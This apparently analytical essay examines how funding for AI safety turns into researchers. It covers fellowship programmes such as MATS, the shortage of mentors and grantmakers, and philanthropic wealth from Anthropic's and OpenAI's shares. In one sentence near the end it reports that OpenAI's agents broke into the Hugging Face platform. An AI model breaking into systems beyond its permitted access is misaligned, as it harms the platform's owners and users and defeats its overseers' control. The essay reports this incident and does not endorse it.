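Freeman and Van Reenen thought the main mistake was the speed of the increase and the sudden stop. They modelled the number of researchers in a field as

K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ) × K(t − 1),

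where K(t) is the number this year, I(t) is the number of newcomers, and δ is the share who leave each year. The total depends on the level of funding, but the number of newcomers depends largely on how fast funding is growing.

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and a tenth leave each year, so it needs 100 newcomers a year to stay the same size. A funder wants to double the field to 2,000 by bringing in a fixed number of newcomers each year, and then keep it at that size.

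| Time taken to double | Newcomers a year while growing | Newcomers a year afterwards | Fall in places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 344 | 200 | 42% |
| 10 years | 254 | 200 | 21% |

The number of places for newcomers falls even though the funder never cuts the budget. A student who started training in the fourth year of the faster plan would find far fewer openings on finishing. The fall was worse at the NIH because inflation was also reducing the budget's real value, and young researchers suffered much of the harm.

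Fast growth is also more disruptive than slow growth. Freeman and Van Reenen assumed that opening five laboratories at once causes more than five times the disruption of opening one, which is plausible if the same senior people have to hire and train everyone. They wanted governments to choose a sustainable level of research and move towards it steadily. They also suggested that each grant include extra money for institutions to save and spend when growth slows. An organisation that saved a tenth of a three-year grant could keep up its usual spending for four months after the grant ended.

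But in the example, the slower plan produces about 1,900 fewer researcher-years of work over the first decade than doubling the field in five years, if newcomers are as productive as everyone else. Freeman and Van Reenen accepted that a sharp increase is sometimes better.

### How AI safety differs

AI safety is small compared with the pool of machine-learning researchers and engineers it can recruit from. The 2025 count described earlier found about 600 technical staff, so a few hundred people changing jobs would greatly expand the safety field with little effect on machine learning. In the formula above, ε should be high for such people, and most of the new money should pay for extra staff. Medicine offers a partial parallel. *NIH research funding and early career physician scientists* reports that the number of qualified doctors entering NIH research training rose while the budget was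 growing and fell afterwards.

The supply of research leads probably responds to funding much more slowly than the supply of junior researchers, so extra money for leads may mostly raise their pay. More funding could therefore have little effect on junior salaries and still make the field's scarcest researchers much more expensive.

Safety researchers can also use more computing power, which can be bought without waiting years for new researchers to train. Romer accepted that extra money could buy more research if equipment was easy to obtain, but argued that governments should then pay for the equipment directly. Equipment made up only 5 to 7 per cent of university research spending in the 1990s. Computing can make up a larger share of spending on AI research, so grants for it may let existing researchers do more without raising anyone's pay.

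Dependence on a few donors makes sudden changes more likely. The NIH budget grew by about 15 per cent a year during the doubling, whereas Coefficient Giving expected its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building to almost triple between 2025 and 2026. If it then held them steady, people now entering the field could face the same shortage of positions as young biologists did after 2003. A fall would be worse, as the loss of FTX's money showed in 2022.

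Time may matter more than any of these differences. Romer cited the creation of computer science as a university subject in the 1960s as a great success of government policy, and its benefits were still growing 40 years later. Someone who expects AI to become extremely dangerous within a few years cannot wait that long, and may reasonably accept that salaries will rise and some training will be wasted in order to get more research done soon. Freeman and Van Reenen argued for favouring younger scientists over equally good older ones because the young have more years to use what they learn. That advantage largely disappears if only the next few years count, which gives funders more reason to pay for experienced people from nearby fields who need little training.

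## How fast training programmes can turn money into researchers

A doctorate in biology takes years, but a newcomer can train for AI safety research in a few months, usually through a paid, full-time fellowship. Fellows then have to find a job. If fellowships work and can grow, extra money should produce researchers much faster in AI safety than it did in medicine after 1998.

### From application to job at MATS

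MATS, the largest of these programmes, takes about four times as many fellows per cohort as it did in 2022. The table draws on MATS's *Summer 2022*, *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*, and on its review of the winter 2023–24 programme. The 2026 figures are the ones MATS announced in advance.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
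| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

In autumn 2026 it also began running three cohorts a year instead of two, according to MATS (2026).

Applications for the MATS cohort that starts in January 2027 closed in early September. Applicants first wrote short answers, named two references and took a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants for experimental work then took tests of research judgement and technical skill, including a coding test of three to five hours. Mentors reviewed those who got through, often with interviews and further tests, and ranked the ones they wanted. MATS made its offers by matching these rankings with the applicants' own.

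MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage* reports that 126 of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, or 5.7 per cent, received offers. A language model screened the applications first, and 1,991 applicants passed. Of these, 804 reached the mentors, who ranked 189.

MATS fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks, usually in Berkeley or London, on a project they develop with their mentor. They meet the mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS employee who helps them plan the work and get past obstacles. Those who show promise can apply for another six to 12 months of funding and mentoring, and in recent cohorts about 80 per cent of those who applied got it. Someone who applied to MATS in September 2026 might finish the main programme in April 2027 and the extension between autumn 2027 and spring 2028.

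Kidd, who co-directs MATS, put the cost of each additional fellow in 2026 at $40,800. Kidd had asked donors for $35,000 per fellow for summer 2025, and MATS had needed $24,400 per fellow for summer 2024. The extension, which costs more than the main programme, pays a stipend of $7,680 a month and up to $8,000 a month for computing. That comes to as much as $94,000 or so over six months, so the $40,800 almost certainly excludes the extension.

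Kidd also reported that 80 per cent of alumni from before 2025 worked on AI safety and that 10 per cent had founded organisations or teams in the field. One founder, Marius Hobbhahn, said that Apollo Research would almost certainly not exist without MATS. The MATS website now puts the share working on AI safety at 75 per cent for alumni from before 2026. This newer group includes people who had only just finished and may still have been looking for work, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that results are getting worse.

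### How many would have joined anyway

The 80 per cent figure depends on what counts as working in AI safety. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, and 72 of them (46 per cent) replied. About half of the respondents had jobs or internships in alignment or in controlling AI systems. Another 29 per cent did alignment research independently, which can mean living on short-term grants. One respondent had found this too stressful to continue.

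Together these groups made up 78 per cent of respondents. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from about 36 per cent, if none of the non-respondents worked in the field, to 90 per cent, if all of them did. MATS said it was also looking up where alumni worked, mostly from public information, so its later figures may be more reliable. In *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Chris Clay examined the careers of more than 600 people from several fellowships and also arrived at about 80 per cent, but called the result preliminary.

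Some of these people would probably have entered the field without a fellowship, and funders also need to know how many. Among the 2023–24 fellows, 24 per cent said they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor that winter if they had not joined MATS, and 21 per cent said they might have taken a job at a technology company unrelated to alignment (they could give more than one answer). In the 2024 survey, 30 per cent of alumni said they would have come without any stipend, which suggests that many were already determined to try the work.

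If C is the cost per fellow, s is the share who end up in AI safety, and a is the share of those who would have done so anyway, then

cost per researcher added = C / [s × (1 − a)].

The table uses Kidd's $40,800 and sets s at 80 per cent. The last column assumes everyone also has a six-month extension and spends the whole computing budget.

| Would have joined anyway | Main programme only | With extension |
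|---|---|---|
| A quarter | $68,000 | $225,000 |
| Half | $102,000 | $337,000 |
| Three-quarters | $204,000 | $674,000 |

The last column overstates the cost of training, because fellows produce research during the extension. The formula also leaves out the benefit of helping someone enter the field two years earlier than they otherwise would have, which may matter a lot if AI is advancing quickly.

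Nobody has good evidence about which row is right. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an audit by an evaluation specialist from outside the field, looked at 17 programmes, including MATS, and found that none had published a comparison group or followed up rejected applicants. When Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, more than 60 per cent named a specific recruitment or training project as one of the most important influences on their career, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. Such projects therefore probably have some effect, but people who have already joined a field can't easily know what they would have done otherwise.

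MATS could learn more by comparing how many applicants on its waiting list and how many of those offered places later work on AI safety. In summer 2026 it put 63 applicants on the list and made offers to 126, and those near the cut-off were probably much alike. Economists used a similar comparison to study scientists who narrowly won or missed an NIH grant. The MATS groups are so small that a difference of less than about 15 percentage points could easily be chance, so MATS would need to combine several cohorts.

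Such a comparison would still miss the effect on other applicants. If an organisation can supervise only two new people and hires two MATS alumni, it turns away two others who might have done the work. The field gains no extra researchers, although the ones hired are better tested. This still helps, because an employer who has seen a fellow's work for three months needs to do less testing of its own, and testing was the slow part of Open Philanthropy's hiring in 2018. John Teichman, who interviewed employers for MATS Research in late 2025, found that they trusted direct experience of working with someone, or a colleague's recommendation, more than credentials, interviews or publications.

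Teichman suggested that mentors fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow that separately assesses research judgement, speed, communication and independence. But an analysis by MATS (2026) found that a single overall impression accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in mentors' scores, so one honest overall rating might give an employer nearly as much information.

### Thousands of fellows and some empty places

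*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety fellowships in 2026. The 2025 count described earlier found only about 1,100 people in the field, including policy staff. Some people do more than one fellowship (about a fifth of those in Clay's data had). But if 1,600 different people finished in 2026 and 80 per cent stayed, the field would need 1,280 new places, more than it had in total a year earlier. MATS's record is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to all these fellows. According to the review, short or remote programmes probably also keep fewer of their participants in the field.

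The acceptance rates of under 3 per cent mentioned earlier make getting in look harder than it is, because the same people apply to several programmes. Suppose the same 1,000 people apply to five fellowships, each with 30 places. Each fellowship accepts 3 per cent of them, but if nobody takes two places, 15 per cent get in somewhere.

More surprisingly, many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. In policy programmes, according to the review, this may mean that too few applicants meet the basic requirements. Cautious selectors also have a reason to leave places empty, because a weak fellow uses up a mentor's time as well as money. MATS has limited the number of fellows assigned to mentors with little time.

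This caution makes sense only if selectors can tell who will be weak. In three earlier MATS cohorts, applications explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in how mentors later rated fellows. The coding test helped predict who got in but not how well mentors thought they did. MATS has no ratings for anyone it rejected, so the test may still have been useful for screening out people who couldn't code. But if other programmes find it as hard to distinguish between good applicants, they could probably fill empty places with the next people on their lists without much loss of quality.

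Mentors' average ratings of fellows also stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. This is weak evidence that growth has not lowered quality, because mentors may grade fellows against one another. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* recommends that programmes tell applicants when they only just missed a place, and let them skip the first stage of applying elsewhere. This would cost little because it uses assessments already paid for.

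### Why experienced people stay scarce

A three-month project can show that someone can run experiments, but employers told Teichman that it was often too short to show whether a fellow could work without close supervision. They especially wanted research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and decide what to do next. Researchers seem to acquire it mainly by making such choices over several years and seeing how they turn out, and a larger stipend does not speed that up.

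BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes a similar demand. Employers wanted people who could take charge of a piece of work from the start and cared strongly about AI risks.

The 2026 review lists research managers, who help researchers plan and finish their work, among the hardest people to hire, even though, unlike research leads, they do not have to be outstanding researchers. The review suggests that AI safety gives researchers more status than managers, whereas in most companies people compete to become managers. The field also trains mostly researchers, so people who would make good managers may never get in. The shortage of grantmakers has some of the same causes.

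Senior operations staff are scarce because the job requires both experience from large organisations and knowledge gained within AI safety. A nonprofit can hire an accountant or a lawyer from outside the field, but someone running a fellowship or heading operations at a small research group usually needs to know the field's people and priorities as well. The review describes a choice between junior people who are committed to the mission and experienced people who do not share it. A vacancy can limit a group's growth, since a good head of operations may make it possible to hire several more researchers.

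Security specialists, who protect models and computer systems from theft and attack, also need years of practice. Few AI safety programmes train them, though MATS now has a systems security track. According to the review, AI models with strong hacking skills could change what employers need from human specialists, so a programme designed today may train people for the wrong work.

### Clay's criticism of the training programmes

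Clay (2025), in *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, argued that the programmes had caused part of this imbalance. He counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of them for people who did not want to be researchers, and each of those three accepted at most 2 per cent of applicants. Yet most of the leaders he spoke to thought the field had a greater need for skills other than research, such as running organisations, policy work and public advocacy.

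Clay thought this did harm in three ways. Programmes reject people who are good but not exceptional at research, even if they would be outstanding at something else. Young people see mostly research fellowships and conclude that research is the way to contribute. A fellowship also offers proof of commitment that an experienced manager from outside lacks, so former researchers have an advantage even for management jobs.

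He imagined two candidates for a senior post managing people. One had gone through MATS, become a researcher and then managed other researchers. The other had a business degree and years of management experience at a technology company. A commenter who had done a lot of hiring would have picked the researcher, because they could teach a researcher to manage adequately but could not give the manager enough technical understanding to set priorities. A mathematics lecturer agreed, having once taught the subject to non-technical people at an effective altruist organisation, all of whom dropped out.

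The reply is convincing about someone who has to choose between research projects, but less so about managers in finance, events or advocacy, who need much less mathematics. It also doesn't answer Clay's first point, since a programme that selects for research ability will find a good advocate only by luck.

Another commenter suggested placing beginners in operations jobs at several organisations, as fellowships do with researchers. Clay had heard that employers were reluctant to take such beginners. A mistake with payroll or a contract can harm the whole organisation, whereas a poor research project mostly wastes the mentor's time, which may explain why funders found research training easier to expand.

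Programmes have since begun to respond. In autumn 2026, MATS added a track for founders and field-builders (people who recruit, train and connect others in the field). Kidd had said on the podcast Into AI Safety that the easiest gains lay in finding "amplifiers", MATS's term for people who help others do more through management and communication.

### Whether AI tools reduce the need for juniors

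AI tools may increase the surplus of juniors. Engineers told Teichman that experienced colleagues used these tools much better, because they noticed when the AI had designed a program badly and told it what to change. Juniors often accepted badly designed programs that someone later had to rewrite. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people who could choose research directions and direct AI systems.

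In late 2025 many employers still wanted researchers who could quickly run experiments within an existing line of work. Anthropic's automated researchers have since done much the same job on problems where a score measures success. That makes the forecast more believable, at least for this kind of research.

In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one person who expected AI to surpass the best human experts in about 2028 said they would already spend less on the early stages of training. Another replied that most of what people in AI safety achieve does not come from their research, and that newcomers no longer need five years' experience to contribute because AI can fill gaps in their knowledge. Teichman's interviews count somewhat against the claim about experience, because a junior who cannot spot an AI's mistakes does not know which gaps it has filled badly.

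Employers that replace juniors with AI save time on supervision, but they leave one another with fewer people who could become research leads a few years later. Whether this matters depends on how soon AI can do the leads' work too.

### How long it takes to produce more mentors

An invented example shows why training juniors quickly does not produce mentors quickly. A field starts with 100 mentors. Each trains three people a year, and a tenth of the trainees become mentors three years later. Nobody leaves. If M(t) is the number of mentors in year t, then from year 3

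M(t) = M(t − 1) + 0.3 × M(t − 3).

Thirty of the first 300 trainees become mentors in year 3, which brings the total to 130. Another 30 join in each of the next two years, making 190 in year 5. People trained by the new mentors start to become mentors themselves only in year 6, when the total reaches 229. These totals are the same whether the field has just enough money to pay everyone or ten times as much.

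By then, the field has trained 2,340 people, of whom 129 have become mentors. It has almost ten other trainees for every mentor, up from three at the end of the first year, even though every part of the system works as planned.

MATS has increased its number of mentors much faster, from seven to 100 in four years, because it recruited researchers who were already working in the field. In 2025 it had 115 applications from would-be mentors and used 57 mentors that summer. But mentoring for MATS takes an hour or more a week for three months, a much smaller commitment than supervising an employee all year, so the example fits research leads at organisations better than it fits MATS. This difference may explain how MATS can find enough mentors while its alumni struggle to find employers with time to supervise them.

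Money can make a difference if it changes the assumptions. Each row below the first changes one of them.

| Assumption | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 130 | 190 | 229 |
| Each mentor trains four people a year | 140 | 220 | 276 |
| A fifth of trainees become mentors | 160 | 280 | 376 |
| Trainees need two years instead of three | 160 | 247 | 307 |
| 50 mentors join from other fields in year 1 | 180 | 270 | 324 |
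| A tenth of mentors leave each year | 103 | 132 | 150 |

Funders can help mentors take on more trainees by paying for research managers, as MATS does. But if each mentor takes on four trainees instead of three and spreads their attention too thinly, the share of trainees who become mentors could fall from 10 per cent to 7.5 per cent, and the programme would produce no more new mentors than before (4 × 7.5 per cent = 3 × 10 per cent).

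Raising the share who become mentors has the largest effect by year 6, but the evidence is also weakest there. Longer funding after a fellowship should help, since people cannot develop judgement if they have to leave the field to earn a living. Kidd wanted money for a one- to two-year residency for senior researchers, which would address the shortage more directly than another cohort of beginners. Nobody yet knows how many more research leads it would produce.

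Trainees may need less time if programmes choose people who have already led research elsewhere. Better pay or more secure funding could persuade existing mentors to stay, which matters because losing a tenth of them each year cancels most of the growth. Paying experienced researchers to move from other fields brings the earliest gain, if they can learn enough about AI safety within a year to guide others. Training more beginners adds no mentors before year 3.

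## Whether funders can place the fortunes made at AI companies

AI safety, which needs years to train a mentor, may soon be offered far more money than it has ever spent. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders and many of its staff have promised to give away much of their wealth. The founders' pledge alone is worth more than twice the $46 billion that Todd counted for all of effective altruism in 2021. The nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI also holds about a quarter of that company.

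### What donors have promised

Anthropic's founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares. The pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30. At those prices, the pledge was worth about $150 billion and then $119 billion.

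The founders can give shares away without losing control of the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share, held by a company that the founders own, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters but no right to any profits. That removes one reason to put off giving. But nobody can force donors to honour this kind of promise, a risk discussed in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

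In October, Anthropic also committed 5 per cent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholder approval. At a company valuation of $1.5 trillion, that stake would be worth $75 billion. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund may never pay for much AI safety work, because Anthropic does its own safety research. Anthropic suggested using the fund for large gifts to traditional nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and bolder responses to AI's effects on jobs.

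Anthropic matches shares that its staff give to charity. According to Bradley Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026), it added three dollars to each dollar that early employees gave, and about half the staff take part in matching. An early employee who gave $1 million in shares therefore directed $4 million to charity. Anthropic pays its part in shares, so other shareholders bear a cost, as Weinberg pointed out in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

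The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26 per cent of OpenAI. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, valued this stake at about $220 billion in May, whereas Bradley Olson valued it at $130 billion in October. The higher figure implies that OpenAI is worth about $850 billion and the lower one $500 billion, so Olson's figure is probably based on an older valuation.

The table lists these sums. For Anthropic's staff, the top of the range is Ransohoff's assumption and the bottom comes from *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026), which models how much of the money AI safety could use.

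| Source | Rough value | What has to happen before it pays for outside AI safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112bn | They sell or transfer shares and choose safety groups |
| Public Benefit Fund | $75bn | Anthropic decides to fund safety work outside the company |
| Anthropic's staff | $11bn to $60bn | They become free to sell or give shares and choose safety groups |
| OpenAI Foundation | $130bn to $220bn | It turns shares into cash and chooses safety groups |

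### When the money can move and where it may go

After a listing, lock-up agreements stop most existing shareholders from selling for a time. MarketWatch reports that Anthropic's current and former staff and non-founder directors could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, worth $26 billion at the offer price. Another 1.3 billion shares come out of lock-up in four steps between 15 December and 2 February, and 1.7 billion more soon after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results. Those totals include shares held by investors, who may not plan to donate anything. According to Pollard, many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

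Some will not want to sell even then. Anthropic let staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, but buyers reportedly struggled to find sellers, and the publication Transformer suggested that many employees expected the company to become more valuable. Employees can also move shares into a donor-advised fund, an account from which they recommend grants later. They get the tax relief at once, but a working charity may wait years for the money.

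Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, counted about $370 billion of philanthropic assets linked to AI and thought they could support $37 billion to $100 billion of spending a year. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected about $40 billion a year if both Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* found such a figure reasonable but warned that the range of possible outcomes was much wider, because they depend on the value of two volatile companies.

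The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives had managed to give away most of their money, though he expected people who see AI as both dangerous and promising to give more urgently.

Much of the money given from these fortunes will go to causes other than AI safety. *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (Fore 2026) reports on gifts for farm animal welfare that followed a popular technology podcast. According to a post in the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work*, donors could spend $50 billion a year effectively, more than Ransohoff's lower estimate for all the new giving. In 2019, about a tenth of effective altruism's spending went to risks from AI. The same share of $37 billion would be $3.7 billion a year, nearly seven times what the main AI safety funders gave in 2025.

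### The people who would give it away

Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. The figure is widely quoted, but Hazell called it a low-confidence estimate that took 20 minutes. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar roles would raise it to perhaps 70 to 90. If 30 to 60 people hand out $1 billion in 2026, each is responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million.

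Hazell had just left Coefficient Giving after two and a half years, during which he regularly saw proposals that were probably good enough fail or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, published in May, Muehlhauser (2026) wrote that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. When the organisation hired one person fewer, that money usually stayed in an account for another year. It often hired fewer people than planned, and it had just extended a deadline because too few people had applied.

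Part of the shortage of grantmakers comes from a change in their work. Coefficient Giving increasingly looks for gaps in the field, recruits founders to fill them, and helps them start their organisations. This takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and Coefficient Giving closed an open call for proposals to make room for it. Muehlhauser was advertising jobs and Hazell was moving to another funder, so both had reasons to stress the need for grantmakers. Still, their account fits what Coefficient Giving's staff said about vetting in 2019.

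Grantmaking teams have grown quickly. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled in the same time. Mendel reported in *three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* that the team's grants also roughly tripled, while their impact per dollar stayed about the same. Impact per dollar should have fallen if the original team had already found the best projects. But the team was judging its own grants, and many were too recent to have produced results.

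A commenter on Muehlhauser's post doubted that the field needed more grantmakers. By the commenter's rough count, 1,400 people worked on AI safety and 50 made grants, so each grantmaker had only 28 people to look after, or about three ten-person organisations. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that a better comparison would include everyone who could work on AI safety if funded. That is fair for a funder trying to enlarge the field, but it makes the shortage hard to measure because nobody knows how many such people there are.

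The blogger Scott Alexander, who has worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well. He asked why Coefficient Giving left money unspent instead of giving them more. Muehlhauser answered that some good organisations want other funders, some would spend extra money less effectively than Coefficient Giving requires, and some are waiting for staff to review them. More grantmakers would help the organisations awaiting review, but those that fall below Coefficient Giving's standard need a funder with a lower one.

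To place $6.84 billion a year, the amount in Chuzeville's model, funders would need 228 grantmakers if each placed $30 million, or 68 if each placed $100 million. If the number of grantmakers grew at Longview's rate from 45, the middle of Hazell's range, it would reach 281 within two years. The whole field probably cannot grow that fast, because funders compete for the same candidates, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that quality might suffer. But finding people to do the funded work looks harder. If each person costs $300,000 a year, $6.84 billion would employ 22,800 people, about 16 times the commenter's estimate of the current field.

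### A model of the coming surplus

Chuzeville published the model in July 2026, four months before Anthropic's listing, and called it a scenario, not a forecast. The model starts with $310.7 billion of philanthropic assets: $221.5 billion at the OpenAI Foundation, $78.3 billion from Anthropic's founders, and $10.9 billion from Anthropic's staff, which the main result leaves out. Chuzeville then estimates how much of the money donors can turn into cash, how much they pay out each year, and what share goes to AI safety, strictly defined.

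In the central case, yearly funding rises from $0.22 billion in 2025 to $0.41 billion in 2027, then jumps to $6.84 billion in 2028 and stays there until 2035. The jump comes from assuming that both the founders and the OpenAI Foundation gain access to cash in 2028. The field can use only $0.92 billion well that year, just over four times its 2025 funding. By the end of 2032, about $20 billion has gone unused. The amount the field can use well catches up with yearly funding in 2033 and reaches $14.86 billion in 2035, more than twice that year's funding.

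The founders supply $3.68 billion of the yearly total and the OpenAI Foundation $3.17 billion, although the foundation has nearly three times as much wealth. Chuzeville therefore assumes that 4.7 per cent of the founders' money goes to AI safety each year but only 1.4 per cent of the foundation's. If both paid out 10 per cent of their assets a year, those rates would mean that safety got 47 per cent of the founders' giving and 14 per cent of the foundation's. The total depends heavily on these shares, which are guesses about what a few people will choose. It also depends on the founders' exact holding, since one more percentage point of Anthropic adds about $326 million a year, one and a half times the field's 2025 funding in the model.

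A simpler calculation shows which assumptions drive the backlog. Let F be the money arriving each year from 2028, C the amount the field can use well in 2028, and g the yearly growth of that capacity. The money left over in the year t years after 2028 is

F − C × (1 + g)^t,

and the backlog is the sum of these amounts until capacity catches up. With F at $6.84 billion, C at $0.92 billion and growth of 50 per cent a year, the backlog is $22 billion, close to Chuzeville's figure. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

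| Assumption changed | Capacity catches up | Backlog by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2033 | $22bn |
| Capacity grows 30% a year | 2036 | $33bn |
| Capacity doubles every year | 2031 | $14bn |
| Capacity starts at $1.84bn | 2032 | $12bn |
| $3.42bn arrives each year | 2032 | $6bn |

Halving the money reduces the backlog more than doubling the starting capacity does. The last row is close to the $3.7 billion AI safety would get if it received a tenth of Ransohoff's lower estimate. The size of the backlog therefore depends at least as much on what donors care about as on how well the field prepares.

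Once the field catches up, it can use each year's new money, but the savings from earlier years remain. Under the original assumptions of the simpler calculation, the field would not finish spending those savings until 2036.

Parts of the model are already out of date. Staff will be able to sell many of their shares in 2027, and the founders' pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price, compared with $78.3 billion in the model. If the founders gave the same proportion to AI safety, they would supply $5.3 billion a year, bringing the annual total to $8.4 billion.

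Capacity may also be growing faster than Chuzeville assumed. Chuzeville's model has it growing about 61 per cent a year, from $0.22 billion in 2025 to $0.92 billion in 2028. Coefficient Giving's commitments alone have been growing much faster, to an expected $1 billion or more in 2026. But Coefficient Giving uses a broader definition, which includes security and field-building, and its grants often last several years. If the average grant lasts two and a half years, $1 billion of commitments pays for $400 million of work a year. The field may therefore still be well below the model's capacity for 2028, but it has two years left to reach it.

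### Ways to use a surplus

Donors could invest the money until the field can use more of it. Whether that makes sense depends mainly on how soon they expect AI to become dangerous. Suppose savings earn 10 per cent a year and each year brings a 20 per cent chance that it becomes too late to help. A dollar kept for a year is worth 1.10 × 0.80, or 88 cents, so waiting is better only if the good each dollar does rises by more than about 14 per cent a year. If the yearly chance is 2 per cent, the saved dollar is worth about $1.08 and waiting looks sensible.

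Coefficient Giving has chosen to spend faster, partly because it expects a wave of new donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so it thinks money is worth more to them today than in two years. The argument is strongest for grants that help organisations grow, because these let the field use more money later. Small donors have a further reason not to wait. Jeff Kaufman, who works on biosecurity, argued in late 2025 that if a lot of money was about to reach the charities he supported, his own donations would do more good before it arrived.

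Training grantmakers is cheap compared with the sums they direct. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post suggested starting people on very small grants or part-time work, then giving the best of them larger budgets. Another pointed out that other fields use part-time outside reviewers. Muehlhauser wrote that several people hired straight from university had directed a lot of money within 18 months, but that Coefficient Giving could take on only a limited number before it needed more managers. Senior researchers who become grantmakers also have to give up other safety work.

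Larger grants use less of grantmakers' time per dollar. Coefficient Giving gave its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will do alignment research. Manifund would need to make more than 6,000 grants of its average size to give away as much. Redwood Research, a technical research group, will get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three. Coefficient Giving has also reduced the number of approvals it requires, so a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after its first conversation with the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for the institute he founded to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety.

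These grants move much of the work of hiring and vetting from the funder to the organisation. Resolution still has to find researchers and people to supervise them, and it may take them from other safety groups. A mistake about a very large organisation is also more serious than one about a small organisation. Large grants make most sense for groups whose managers have already shown they can run a growing team.

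Unlike new staff, computing power does not need to be trained or supervised. If half of the $6.84 billion went to computing, the field would need about 11,400 people instead of 22,800. Coefficient Giving already encourages research groups to ask for larger computing budgets. Some people would go further and save tens of billions of dollars to buy computing for AI systems that can do safety research themselves. Results from Anthropic's automated researchers suggest that this could work on tasks where a score measures success. But nobody knows whether nonprofits could buy enough computing once companies want it for the same purpose. More experiments also will not help much if people cannot tell which results matter.

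Funders could also accept weaker projects. If they expect to fund projects of a certain quality in 2028, they have little reason to reject better ones in 2026, unless those would do harm or take up staff that stronger projects need. Coefficient Giving still expects to turn down many good proposals because it wants to focus on its most important bets. A funder can also keep its standard but spend less time checking whether each project meets it. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post thought AI safety funders were already investigating less thoroughly than a year earlier. Another urged care, citing Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI as one that looked bad in hindsight.

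Spending more now on growing organisations and computing seems better than leaving most of the money invested, at least for donors who expect dangerous AI within a few years. They need not spend it all on AI safety, because global health charities can use billions of dollars with far less vetting. Pollard reports that Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026, expecting much more money for such work.

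### Money from the companies under scrutiny

Many safety groups test Anthropic's models, criticise its policies or advise governments on how to regulate it. These groups may be less willing to find fault if Anthropic's founders and staff become their main donors. A critical report that lowered Anthropic's share price by 1 per cent from the offer price would reduce the value of the founders' pledge by $1.1 billion, about as much as Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026.

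Donors could bias the field without putting pressure on anyone. Transformer expected their money to favour evaluations, alignment research and practical policy work over groups such as PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI. Anthropic's staff mostly think that building advanced AI can be justified, and they may sincerely prefer research that assumes the same. As groups that share this view grow, they will train more of the field's newcomers. Outsiders may also dismiss the field as a lobby for Anthropic's shareholders, even if its research is sound. Transformer disclosed that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, so it has its own interest in the matter.

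The money could also disappear at a bad time. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. Redwood Research, for example, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and it relies on Coefficient Giving, which expects much of its future growth to come from AI wealth. Suppose a safety group gets 60 per cent of its $10 million budget from donors who give a fixed number of Anthropic shares each year. If a serious accident halves the share price, the group loses $3 million just as governments want more help from it.

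Donors can reduce this second risk by selling shares soon after they are allowed to, diversifying their investments, and paying for several years of work in advance. The collapse of FTX is an imperfect comparison. Kaufman told Transformer that charities would not have to return gifts of legitimately earned shares even if the AI industry crashed. But a group that had hired people in the hope of further gifts would still have to lay them off.

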